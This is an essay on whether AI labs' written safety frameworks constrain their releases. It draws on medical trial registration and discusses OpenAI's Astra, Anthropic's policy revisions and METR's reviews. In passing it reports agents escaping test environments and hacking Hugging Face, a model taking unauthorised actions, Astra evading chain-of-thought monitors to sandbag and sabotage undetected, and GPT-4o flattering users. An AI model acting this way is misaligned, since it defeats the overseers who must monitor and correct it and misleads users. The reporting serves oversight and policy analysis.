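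Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. They think less publication bias and fewer false positives plausibly explain part of the difference.

A 96% success rate is hard to believe in any field that tests uncertain ideas, so the ordinary papers must omit many failures. But researchers choose which format to use, and they may send their most doubtful hypotheses to registered reports, where a negative result won't prevent publication. Some registered reports also repeat earlier studies that people already distrusted. A fairer comparison would pair each registered report with a similar ordinary paper. O'Mahony (2023) built a database to do this in *Comparative Analysis of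 Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, and noted that there had been relatively little evidence on whether the format works as intended.

A company could copy the registered report by promising to publish its assessment of a model whatever the result. This would remove one reason to favour a positive conclusion, but the company would still want to sell the model, whereas the psychologists were already assured of the publication they wanted.

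### Switched outcomes

Registering an outcome in advance doesn't guarantee that researchers will keep to it. In 2009, Sylvain Mathieu and colleagues found that the published main outcome differed from the registered one in 46 of 147 properly registered trials (31%). They could tell which way the change had pushed the result in 23 of the 46, and in 19 of those it favoured a significant finding.

Ben Goldacre and colleagues at Oxford later compared 67 new trials in five leading medical journals with the researchers' original plans. On average, each paper included more than five outcomes that the researchers had added without declaring them. The team found discrepancies serious enough to justify a correction letter in 58 trials and wrote to the journals about all of them. The journals published 23 of the letters.

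These findings help explain why registration might have worked better for the institute's heart trials than for medicine in general, since the institute was a single funder that took disclosure seriously. They also show why registration is useful even when people ignore it. Goldacre's team could catch the switches only because the researchers had registered specific outcomes, such as deaths within 30 days. If they had registered "meaningful improvement" instead, nobody could have shown that they had switched.

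### How specific are the labs' criteria?

An AI lab's safety framework works roughly like a trial registration, because the lab uses it to describe in advance what would count as dangerous and how it would respond. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a report for SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve companies' frameworks. They scored each company from 0% (no mention) to 100% (exemplary) on each of 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

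Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best provision from each of its rivals would have scored 54%. Scores on individual criteria are more useful for judging whether a framework constrains a lab's decisions.

| What Stelling and colleagues looked for | Scores of the twelve companies |
|---|---|
| Rules for go or no-go decisions: who decides, and on what basis | Ten score 50% or more, and six of those score 75% |
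| A commitment to stop if safeguards fall short | Four score 50%, the highest; eight score 25% or less |
| Numerical thresholds for dangerous abilities | Eight score 10% or less |
| Numerical targets for safeguards against misuse | None scores above 10% |

The companies did best at specifying how a decision would be made and much worse at specifying which results would decide it. A lab can describe exactly which committee will meet, which report it will read and who will sign off, without committing to refuse anything. Those rules probably make a favourable rationale for an unsafe model somewhat less likely, since they bring in more people who might object. But the 95% in the outsider's arithmetic is unlikely to fall far as long as a lab can approve a model whatever the results.

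OpenAI wrote one of the few thresholds that an outsider could try to check. Its most serious level for AI that improves itself includes producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeping that up for several months. Stelling and colleagues found that thresholds more typically use the phrase "meaningful uplift", meaning that the model significantly helps someone cause harm. Two honest experts could disagree about whether the same test results show meaningful help.

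The companies' tolerance for risk was vaguer still. None expressed it as a combination of the severity and likelihood of harm. OpenAI puts figures on severe harm but does not say what probability of it the company would accept. So two readers who agreed that a model added a one in 10,000 chance of severe harm could not use OpenAI's framework to determine whether the company should release it.

These scores have limits. Stelling and colleagues scored only what companies promised in their frameworks, so a careful but secretive lab would do badly. They also note that a lab could score well by defining its thresholds clearly but setting them too high to catch a dangerous model. The benchmark is deliberately demanding for such a young industry. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third. But the central finding doesn't depend on fine judgments about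 scores, because anyone can check whether a framework contains numbers.

### Later scores

By the summer of 2026 several companies had rewritten their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) used SaferAI's indicators but had its own panel of experts grade nine companies. For safety frameworks, the panel gave Anthropic a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. The other four, which had not published a framework, received a D- or an F. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, reported that thresholds were still "rarely quantitative".

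These letters can't show whether the frameworks became more specific after SaferAI's study. They cover whole frameworks, including who oversees them, and each panel member chose how much weight to give each part. The institute's notes on individual companies, which cover evidence up to early June 2026, are a better guide:

- **OpenAI:** its thresholds were mostly qualitative, and the institute found no clear link between them and particular tests.
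- **Google DeepMind:** all its thresholds were qualitative.
- **Meta:** it used test scores to classify cybersecurity risk but disclosed no thresholds for chemical and biological risk.
- **xAI:** it had numerical thresholds for biological and chemical risk and for loss of control, but it did not say which safeguards would follow if a model crossed them.

xAI's case shows that a number is not enough. If a lab publishes a maximum score but no consequence for exceeding it, it can exceed the score and release the model anyway, and still not have broken a promise.

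The broader *International AI Safety Report 2026 (2026)* agrees that frameworks typically lack explicit numerical risk thresholds like those used in aviation and nuclear power. It adds that outsiders have done little to check whether companies comply, partly because most frameworks are recent and nobody has standardised the audits.

Imprecise wording has already caused a dispute. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a 2026 safety report in which OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards for a model might not appear to meet the standard in its own framework. OpenAI called the wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require safeguards against misalignment only for models that could also work on their own for long periods, an ability it has no robust way to measure. The commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler concluded that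 the wording was clear, and no independent body could settle the matter before the model was released.

OpenAI may well have meant what it said. But outsiders learned of this reading in the safety report for a model that OpenAI had already tested, so they couldn't tell whether someone had come up with it to suit that model. OpenAI could have prevented the argument by adding a sentence to the framework a year earlier.

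### When a fixed threshold misfires

Labs have a serious reason to avoid rigid criteria, because the science of testing AI models changes quickly. Suppose a lab promises in January not to release any model that scores above 60 on a biology test. By June, researchers have found that the test mostly measures recall of textbook facts, and a harmless model scores 70. The lab must either hold back a safe product or break its promise. The threshold could also prove too lenient, if someone finds a prompting technique that gets dangerous help from a model that scored 55.

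The outsider's arithmetic shows that a badly chosen threshold does most damage through mistaken refusals. Suppose that the second lab's criteria still let through only 30% of unacceptable releases but now let through only 70% of acceptable ones. A favourable rationale would raise her confidence to 95.5%, almost as high as before. But out of 1,000 releases, the lab would block 270 acceptable ones along with 70 unacceptable ones, so about four in five of its refusals would be mistakes. The staff would soon notice and start to treat the criteria as an obstacle to get around.

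Stelling and colleagues accept that vague wording may be a practical response to uncertainty. They also cite the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which argues that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic relied mainly on a similar argument when it rewrote its policy in February 2026.

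Competitors' behavior is a weaker reason for vague criteria than scientific uncertainty is. A lab can't write down in advance what researchers will discover about a test, but it already knows that competitors may release dangerous models. It could fix its response now, for example by naming the safeguards it would keep whatever anyone else did. If it only promises to decide sensibly at the time, it will be judging its own arguments. Zvi makes this complaint about Anthropic's new policy in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*: "They decide what is a good argument."

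Criteria can be specific without being test scores. A lab could say it will not release a model without extra safeguards if testers with no security training can use it to break into a defended practice network within a week. The lab would have to judge which network to use, but an outsider could still tell whether the testers had succeeded, and the criterion would remain sensible after any particular benchmark became obsolete.

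Medicine also has a way to revise criteria without hiding the change. Researchers can amend a trial's registration, but the registry keeps the earlier versions with their dates, so a reader can see whether the main outcome was changed before or after the data came in. Stelling and colleagues similarly recommend that labs publish a log of changes to their frameworks, with reasons. They found that some revisions had made commitments weaker or vaguer without a clear explanation, so outsiders could not tell whether a lab had learned something or was backing away from its commitments.

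A log would be most useful with a rule about timing. If a lab changed a threshold before testing the first model it applied to, outsiders could reasonably treat the new threshold as set in advance. If the lab changed it after seeing the results, it could publish the verdict under both versions. In the biology example, the lab would report that the model had failed the January rule, explain why the test measured the wrong thing, and describe the evidence it used instead. It could still release the model, and a reader who found the explanation weak would know which step to dispute.

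The lab could also list each model when testing begins and later record whether it released the model, delayed it, added safeguards or dropped it. Trial registries work in a similar way, letting people notice when a study starts but its results never appear. The list would show how often a lab's criteria had led it to hold a model back, which is the closest an outsider could get to estimating whether her 95% should be nearer 30%. If a lab reported no refusals for years, all its models might have been safe, but she would have only its favourable rationales to go on.

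## Have written rationales changed what AI labs released?

Outsiders cannot know what a lab would have released without a written safety framework, but the order of events gives some clues. A document probably mattered if the lab wrote it before knowing how a model would perform, then made a sacrifice the document called for, and had no other pressing reason to do so. The last condition is hard to meet because labs tend to become cautious just after something has gone wrong.

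### OpenAI's Astra

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, well before its models came near the dangers the framework covers. A model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI must then have stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

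After a few days of tests on the unreleased model Astra, OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August 2026 that it could not rule out the Critical level. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It stopped all work on Astra that did not yet meet new security requirements, and had automated monitors read the model's reasoning whenever it worked as an agent, including during training.

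Further tests removed most of the doubt. Astra got full marks on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than OpenAI's previous model, and during the test it found and used two undisclosed flaws. On 1 September, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release.

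OpenAI released it as GPT-6 Astra two days later. A limited set of organisations got it first, and paying subscribers and developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The standard version refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks, including writing code that demonstrates an attack, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI kept the strongest functions for a small group of testers.

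OpenAI would probably have slowed down for a while without the framework. In July, its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks while it secured its research systems, and it attributes the pause to the break-in. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, reports that OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments at least three times in three weeks.

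Anthropic's behaviour that summer also suggests that an incident can be enough to make a lab pause training. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in mid-August Anthropic saw no need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) attributes the pause to two incidents reported in late July, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that each team had to meet set criteria before going back.

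The framework's influence is easier to see in what OpenAI did after the two-week pause. Because Astra might be Critical, OpenAI extended its monitoring from training and tests to every use of the model with tools. It estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. On 18 August it was still holding back its largest planned training run, which it restarted ten days later, and a significant number of Astra jobs that did not yet meet the stricter security rules. Sam Altman, the chief executive, presented the slowdown as what OpenAI had always said it would do if its models' abilities outran its safety work.

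The restrictions on customers are harder to attribute to the framework. OpenAI had been adding cybersecurity safeguards since February, when it first treated a released model as "High", one level below Critical, so it would probably have restricted Astra somewhat anyway. But Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of attempts to bypass its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for the previous model, and OpenAI expected the new safeguards to obstruct more legitimate work than it wanted in the long run. The framework probably made the release later and more restricted, but there is little sign that OpenAI seriously considered not releasing Astra.

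The August announcement may have influenced OpenAI more than the September one. OpenAI had not finished its tests or safeguards on 7 August, when it told customers and rivals that the model might be too dangerous to handle in the usual way. Releasing Astra without visibly stronger protection would then have been embarrassing. By 1 September the launch was two days away, and concluding that the safeguards were inadequate would have been much more disruptive.

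In explaining why it released Astra, OpenAI disclosed a weakness in one of its safeguards. The company relies partly on monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before answering. *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, reported that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote there. When researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too.

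OpenAI answered that Astra was also less likely to misbehave. In tests where models could attack surrounding systems instead of solving the assigned task, the previous model tried to do so 56% of the time and Astra never did. The argument is reasonable, but OpenAI did not say how much harder to monitor Astra would have had to be for the company to delay the release.

On 9 September, six days after the launch, OpenAI revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to add that an absence of observed failures did not establish that the model would be reliable in other settings. The people approving the release may have known this already, but customers who read the card on launch day did not see this caveat.

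### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 is a clearer case because no public incident came before it. At the time, Anthropic's policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on the safety levels that biology laboratories use. ASL-3 was for models that could significantly help someone with basic technical training obtain or make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon.

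In October 2024, seven months before it needed these safeguards, Anthropic published non-binding plans for them. It would vet customers who wanted fewer restrictions, scan prompts and answers in real time, review conversations more slowly afterwards, and respond quickly to newly discovered ways around the protections. It also listed security measures against theft of the model's weights.

The tests of Opus 4 were ambiguous. In one trial, people drafting plans to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as well with Opus 4 as with the internet alone. Anthropic had ruled out that any earlier model had crossed the threshold, but it concluded that it could not rule this out for Opus 4. On 22 May, it released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 with its ordinary safeguards.

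Without the policy, Anthropic would probably have released Opus 4 at about the same time with weaker safeguards. The safeguards used computing power and blocked some harmless questions, no law required them, and nobody had shown that the model was dangerous. The main reason for doubt is that OpenAI announced similar preparations for biology in June 2025, so the industry may have been moving toward such safeguards anyway. But OpenAI was following its own written framework, so its example does not show what a lab without one would have done.

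Anthropic and OpenAI each acted because they could not rule out danger, which is a much easier condition to meet than proving it. If Anthropic's safety team had needed to prove danger before getting ASL-3 safeguards, it would probably still have been running trials when Opus 4 launched.

On 14 May, eight days before the release, Anthropic also amended a footnote in the policy about which thieves its ASL-3 security had to stop. The footnote had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic called the revision minor, and stopping a skilled employee who already has access is very difficult. Still, the security standard it met on 22 May was easier than the one it had promised before the amendment. Outsiders could see this because Anthropic had written down the old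 standard and published the change with its date.

### GPT-4o and the testers who had doubts

OpenAI made a worse decision in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Users complained, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April, three days after finishing the rollout.

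OpenAI wrote on 2 May that its pre-launch tests had looked good and that a small trial suggested users liked the new version. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Its leaders decided to launch based on the users' reactions, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

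OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, already included an instruction not to be sycophantic, but nobody had to show that an update met this standard before releasing it. The Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI had revised ten days earlier, covered severe harms such as weapons and cyberattacks, so a chatbot's flattery did not cross any of its thresholds.

Requiring a written reply to the testers might have changed the decision. The best evidence for releasing the update was that users liked it, and they would also like a model that flattered them. Someone writing a paragraph on why the testers were wrong had a fair chance of noticing this. But the writer could just as easily have argued that the testers' worry was vague and the trial results were clear. The jam experiments suggest that people who must give reasons often favour whatever is easiest to put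 into words.

OpenAI listed several changes in its account. It would:

- explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and treat problems such as deception or unreliability as reasons to block it, even when it could not measure them well and user trials looked good;
- add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to testers who try the model by hand;
- let some users volunteer to try updates early;
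- announce even small updates, with their known limitations.

This explanation came too late to affect the April release, but it may have improved later ones. A tester who is uneasy about a model can now cite a written rule that such unease can stop a launch. Outsiders can't tell how often anyone has used the rule. By the time of Astra, OpenAI also had alignment tests that could block its staff from using a new model, a similar check at an earlier stage.

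### When Anthropic broke its rules and changed them

Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, five of them in 2026.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First policy |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Longer gap between tests; more flexibility |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Two separate thresholds for automated AI research; new threshold for help to state weapons programmes |
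| 2.2 | May 2025 | More insiders excluded from ASL-3 security |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Complete rewrite, with Risk Reports and safety roadmaps |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clearer threshold for automated AI research; Anthropic's freedom to pause stated explicitly |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Long-Term Benefit Trust can request external review and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revised threshold for new biological and chemical weapons |
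| 3.4 | July 2026 | Version in force during the November 2026 dispute described below |

When Anthropic wrote version 2.0 of its policy, it reviewed its first year and found four places where it had not fully followed the policy as written. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It had replaced some of the tasks the policy named for testing a model's ability to work alone, without updating the policy. Some of its tests lacked basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step or try several times. It had not designed its tests in one area to provide the safety margin the policy called for to allow for models trained with six times as much effective computing power.

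Anthropic judged that each of these lapses had posed at most a minimal risk to its models' safety, and that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of whether it followed them. It extended the three-month interval to six months so that staff would not have to rush, clarified the wording about the tasks, and noted in the new policy that it could not yet confidently predict a sixfold margin. The weak testing techniques were the only lapse it addressed mainly by changing its practice, which it did by tracking the gaps.

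Critics could fairly complain that when Anthropic's practice didn't match its policy, it mostly changed the policy. But a three-day delay is trivial, and staff used the time to get better results. Outsiders learned of this only because Anthropic had written down a deadline and then admitted missing it. The policy seems to have made Anthropic more open about its testing, though there is no sign that the shortfalls affected a release.

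### Why Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

Under the earlier versions, Anthropic promised to stop training a model, or to hold it back, if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Version 3.0 replaced that promise with the Risk Reports, roadmaps with detailed safety goals, and a separate list of measures that Anthropic thinks the whole industry should adopt.

One of Anthropic's reasons for dropping its promise to pause was a collective action problem, in which each company would be safer if all of them were careful but loses out by being careful alone. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's warning that pausing while others went ahead "could result in a world that is less safe". The argument is that the careful company would lose its influence over customers, researchers and lawmakers, and less careful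 companies would set the pace.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes the other half of this theory in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), written nine months after the rewrite. He wants a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy responsible practices because those practices attract good staff and customers. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which safety practice made them choose Anthropic. This race works best when Anthropic is a leader in the field, though he admits that leading also speeds up the field.

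SaferAI's 2025 scores showed that the race had not produced many promises to stop. If rivals had not copied Anthropic's promise after more than two years, the company could reasonably doubt that the promise was doing much good as an example.

The other reason was that the thresholds had become ambiguous. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of its entry-level researchers. But it admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had a similar problem in biology, where its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could not show that the risk was low but had not shown that it was high.

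The rule that had worked for Opus 4 was therefore becoming much harder to follow. A lab that can't rule out a danger can add filters if the danger calls for them, but if it calls for safeguards no company yet knows how to build, the lab may have to stop altogether, perhaps because of a danger that doesn't exist. This gives the lab a reason to avoid declaring a model dangerous, a perverse incentive that Anthropic blamed on its old policy.

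Anthropic took a sensible approach with Opus 4.6 by writing the kind of sabotage report that crossing the threshold would have required, without declaring that the model had crossed it. The report gave readers an argument to examine, but Anthropic published it after releasing the model.

Critics saw Anthropic as breaking its best-known promise just as the promise began to matter. A promise to pause only has value when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic's competitors were already well known in 2023. Version 2.0 even let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold with weaker ones, as long as Anthropic publicly acknowledged the danger and pressed the US government to regulate. Critics could reasonably ask why Anthropic dropped the general rule without first using this exception and defending its choice in a particular case.

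People had also relied on the promise. Some researchers joined Anthropic partly because of it, and lawmakers could cite it as proof that companies would restrain themselves. In the DACA case, the Supreme Court expected the government to weigh such reliance before ending a programme. Anthropic explained why the promise was a burden, but it was less convincing about what it owed people who had believed the promise.

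Mowshowitz, who has criticised Anthropic for years, writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that its safety culture is relatively strong but still inadequate for the problem. He argues that people's opinion of the company depends on how hard they think the problem is, which may also explain why the two sides read version 3.0 so differently. People who expect careful engineering to be enough can see the Risk Reports as a better tool, while those who expect that a lab will one day have to stop, at great cost, have lost the only written promise that it would.

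Anthropic's actions later in 2026 give some support to each side. It paused training after the July incidents and held back releases in November, though no rule required it to. OpenAI also slowed down over Astra, which weakens the argument that a company that pauses will always do so alone. But each company chose when its pause began and how long it lasted.

### Rewording the threshold for automated research

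The threshold Anthropic has changed most is the point at which AI speeds up AI research so much that people might lose control of the process. In version 2.1 it had two levels, fully automating entry-level research and dramatically accelerating progress. In version 3.0 Anthropic described the acceleration as compressing two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one.

Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI doubles the speed at which models improve or that it doubles the productivity of researchers. In version 3.1, Anthropic specified that it meant the first, and said the new wording did not significantly change the policy.

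The two readings are far apart, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows why. Models improve partly because companies use more computing power to train them and partly because researchers find better methods. Suppose that each normally supplies half of a year's progress, and that computing power keeps growing at its usual rate. For total progress to double, better methods must supply three times as much as before:

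0.5 (computing power) + 1.5 (better methods) = 2

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so tripling the rate takes nine times as much labour. Cotra allows for uncertainty and gets a range of four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she guesses that sustaining the doubled pace now takes about ten times as much labour, though she calls this very uncertain.

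A reader who thought the threshold concerned productivity would have expected Anthropic to declare it met when AI made researchers twice as productive. Anthropic instead chose to define it by the speed of progress, so it might not be met until researchers were about ten times as productive. Anthropic probably meant this from the start, since two years of progress in one more naturally describes speed. But the sentence had been in the policy for five weeks before Anthropic settled what it meant.

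Anthropic listed a further update to this threshold among the policy changes in its August Risk Report. Under the version in force since July, the threshold is met only if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress, automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of that doubling, and the trend seems likely to lead to still greater acceleration. Anthropic compares the current pace with both the pace it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained progress it saw before AI was helping much.

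### Did Anthropic meet the threshold in November 2026?

In August, Anthropic reported that AI had accelerated its progress by less than a factor of two. METR, which had seen the private version of the report, disagreed about how close Anthropic was to that threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

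Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to matter. The dispute was about causes and timing. Anthropic was fairly confident that progress had sped up in 2025 for reasons other than AI, but also believed that AI had become a key factor in keeping the pace up. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, judged that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She relied on the published findings that progress had roughly doubled between October 2025 and October 2026, and that AI was probably the main reason it was still so fast. Most of the evidence that METR found most informative is redacted, so other readers can't easily choose between her judgment and Anthropic's.

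Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had to describe the same question to investors. Zinner compared three versions of the filing:

- **26 October:** Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- **2 November:** it added that it had already failed to notice one in time in the past. By this point it also warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
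- **10 November:** it declared that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and not on what it had observed from current ones. It deleted a sentence stating that none of its current models exceeded the threshold.

Anthropic's system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is dated the day before that last filing. In it, Anthropic concluded that the model did not meet the threshold but called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that the card and the filing can both be true, because the card is about a single model and the filing is about where Anthropic's research is heading. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

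Allowing a lab to act on expectations is a good rule, because test results show how fast research was moving some months ago, and a lab that waits for them will always respond late. Anthropic's judgment also went against its commercial interest in at least one way, since it told investors about a danger just before asking them for money. But an expectation is even harder for outsiders to check than a measurement, and Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

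### What followed from declaring the threshold met

Anthropic activated part of its policy just before the share sale, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report. This presumably means the measures planned for this threshold. Besides logging its development work and searching the logs with AI, Anthropic would do more ambitious security research and test its models' alignment more systematically. Its own testers should become better at getting past its safeguards than all the outsiders it pays to find weaknesses.

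None of these measures requires Anthropic to delay a model. The stricter steps are on the industry-wide list, which Anthropic does not commit to following alone. The Future of Life Institute and its chair, Max Tegmark, condemned the company for racing towards AI that can build its own successors. In their view, Anthropic announced that it had reached a danger line and then kept going, as its policy allowed.

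Anthropic did slow down three weeks after the declaration. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January, delayed the full internal use of a frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. It will extend the training delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety work by January. Amodei wrote that no incident prompted the decision. The delay let Anthropic move staff to security, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems.

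The policy probably deserves only part of the credit. Its planned response to the threshold includes no pause, and Anthropic was also under other pressures. Amodei had publicly called for slower development in September, and in October the company had set itself a deadline of 15 January for a policy on the pace of research, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). But because of the threshold, Anthropic's staff had spent months measuring how much AI was speeding up their work, and METR had a specific claim to dispute. Without it, Amodei might still have slowed development, but with a much vaguer idea of how fast the company was working.

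Anthropic also committed to waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making later models more capable. Amodei considers even a short wait useful because it prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop the next one. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him calling a six-week delay "very substantial" when the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

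The Straits Times pointed out that Amodei himself had recommended a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Because he made that recommendation publicly, readers can see that Anthropic adopted a period less than a quarter as long. He says the company may lengthen it over time.

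## Can outsiders use the rationales to check AI labs?

Most people who read a lab's rationale can compare it only with other public information. Since 2025, METR, the non-profit that questioned Anthropic's estimate of how much AI had sped up its research, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk arguments with access to unpublished material. Its reviews are the clearest evidence of what a careful outsider can find and what a company can stop that outsider from publishing.

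### Sixteen colleagues and one question

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating scientific research. It relied mainly on a judgment that the model could not do the whole job of an entry-level researcher at the company. Its models did so well on most of its tests that it could no longer tell from the scores whether this was true, so it surveyed 16 staff members instead.

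METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) covers this survey in detail, because Anthropic shared the questions privately. The survey, titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", was introduced to staff as "one of our main inputs on ruling out or in ASL-4", the level above the safeguards Anthropic had adopted for Opus 4. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. It appeared in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see" in that time. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

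Five people chose a higher answer. Anthropic messaged them directly to clarify what they meant. It reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic wrote, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

METR objected most seriously to the survey's lowest answer option. Anthropic wanted to show that the risk was very low, but that option covered both a 1% chance and a 45% chance. If all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, they would still have unanimously answered that it was unlikely. METR suggested adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people write in any percentage.

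METR was less worried about the survey's framing. It did not mind Anthropic telling staff what the survey was for, and the opening line did mention ruling the level in as well as out. But METR thought the title, opening line and table label could make people somewhat more likely to give answers that ruled the level out. Employees who read that the company doesn't expect to see an ability know which answer it expects.

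The follow-up creates a problem even if nobody feels any pressure. Suppose eight of the 16 think the model meets the threshold and eight think it doesn't, and two people on each side misread the question and tick the wrong box. The survey still shows eight on each side because the mistakes cancel out. If the company then talks only to the eight who answered that the model meets the threshold, it will find the two who misread the question and report six against ten. Nobody will contact the two who made the opposite mistake, so the follow-up will have made an accurate total wrong.

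METR classified the follow-up as a minor issue. It thought people might feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey, but had no reason to think these follow-ups had involved strong pressure. It had seen only summaries of the conversations. Anthropic could have avoided most of the problem by also questioning a few of the 11 people who gave the lowest answer.

METR also doubted that staff could judge such questions accurately. It cited its own 2025 trial of experienced programmers, who believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster when the tools had slowed them down by 19%.

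METR found one plain error. Anthropic had counted one of the five people among those who did not believe the model met the threshold, but it told METR privately that this person had never directly answered the question in the follow-up and "was clearly answering something different". In a summary of its original review, METR (2026) called this a significant issue and proposed a more accurate sentence, which said that one person had not directly answered and the other 15 put the chance below 50%. In April METR sent Anthropic a second version of the review, which took into account the corrections it expected Anthropic to make. These were to disclose the missing answer and to add the word "modest", which the Risk Report had left out, to the description of the improved tools.

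The correction changed one of 16 answers, but no ordinary reader could have asked for it. Anthropic had disclosed in the Opus 4.6 system card that five people first gave higher answers, but only someone who could question the company would learn that one of the five never gave a lower answer.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but found the evidence in the report inadequate to establish it. It also found a gap in the argument. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research, but AI might speed up progress enormously before it can do that. If models did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, that work could move much faster while people still chose the direction of research. A better survey would not have filled this gap. Anthropic's measure of acceleration, and the November dispute about it, concerned this possibility of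 faster progress without full automation.

### Evidence that arrives after the release

METR thought Anthropic had failed to support its conclusion, but agreed with it because of other evidence. METR had run its own tests on Opus 4.6, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it substantially automating a dangerous field of research. If METR had relied only on the Risk Report, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic.

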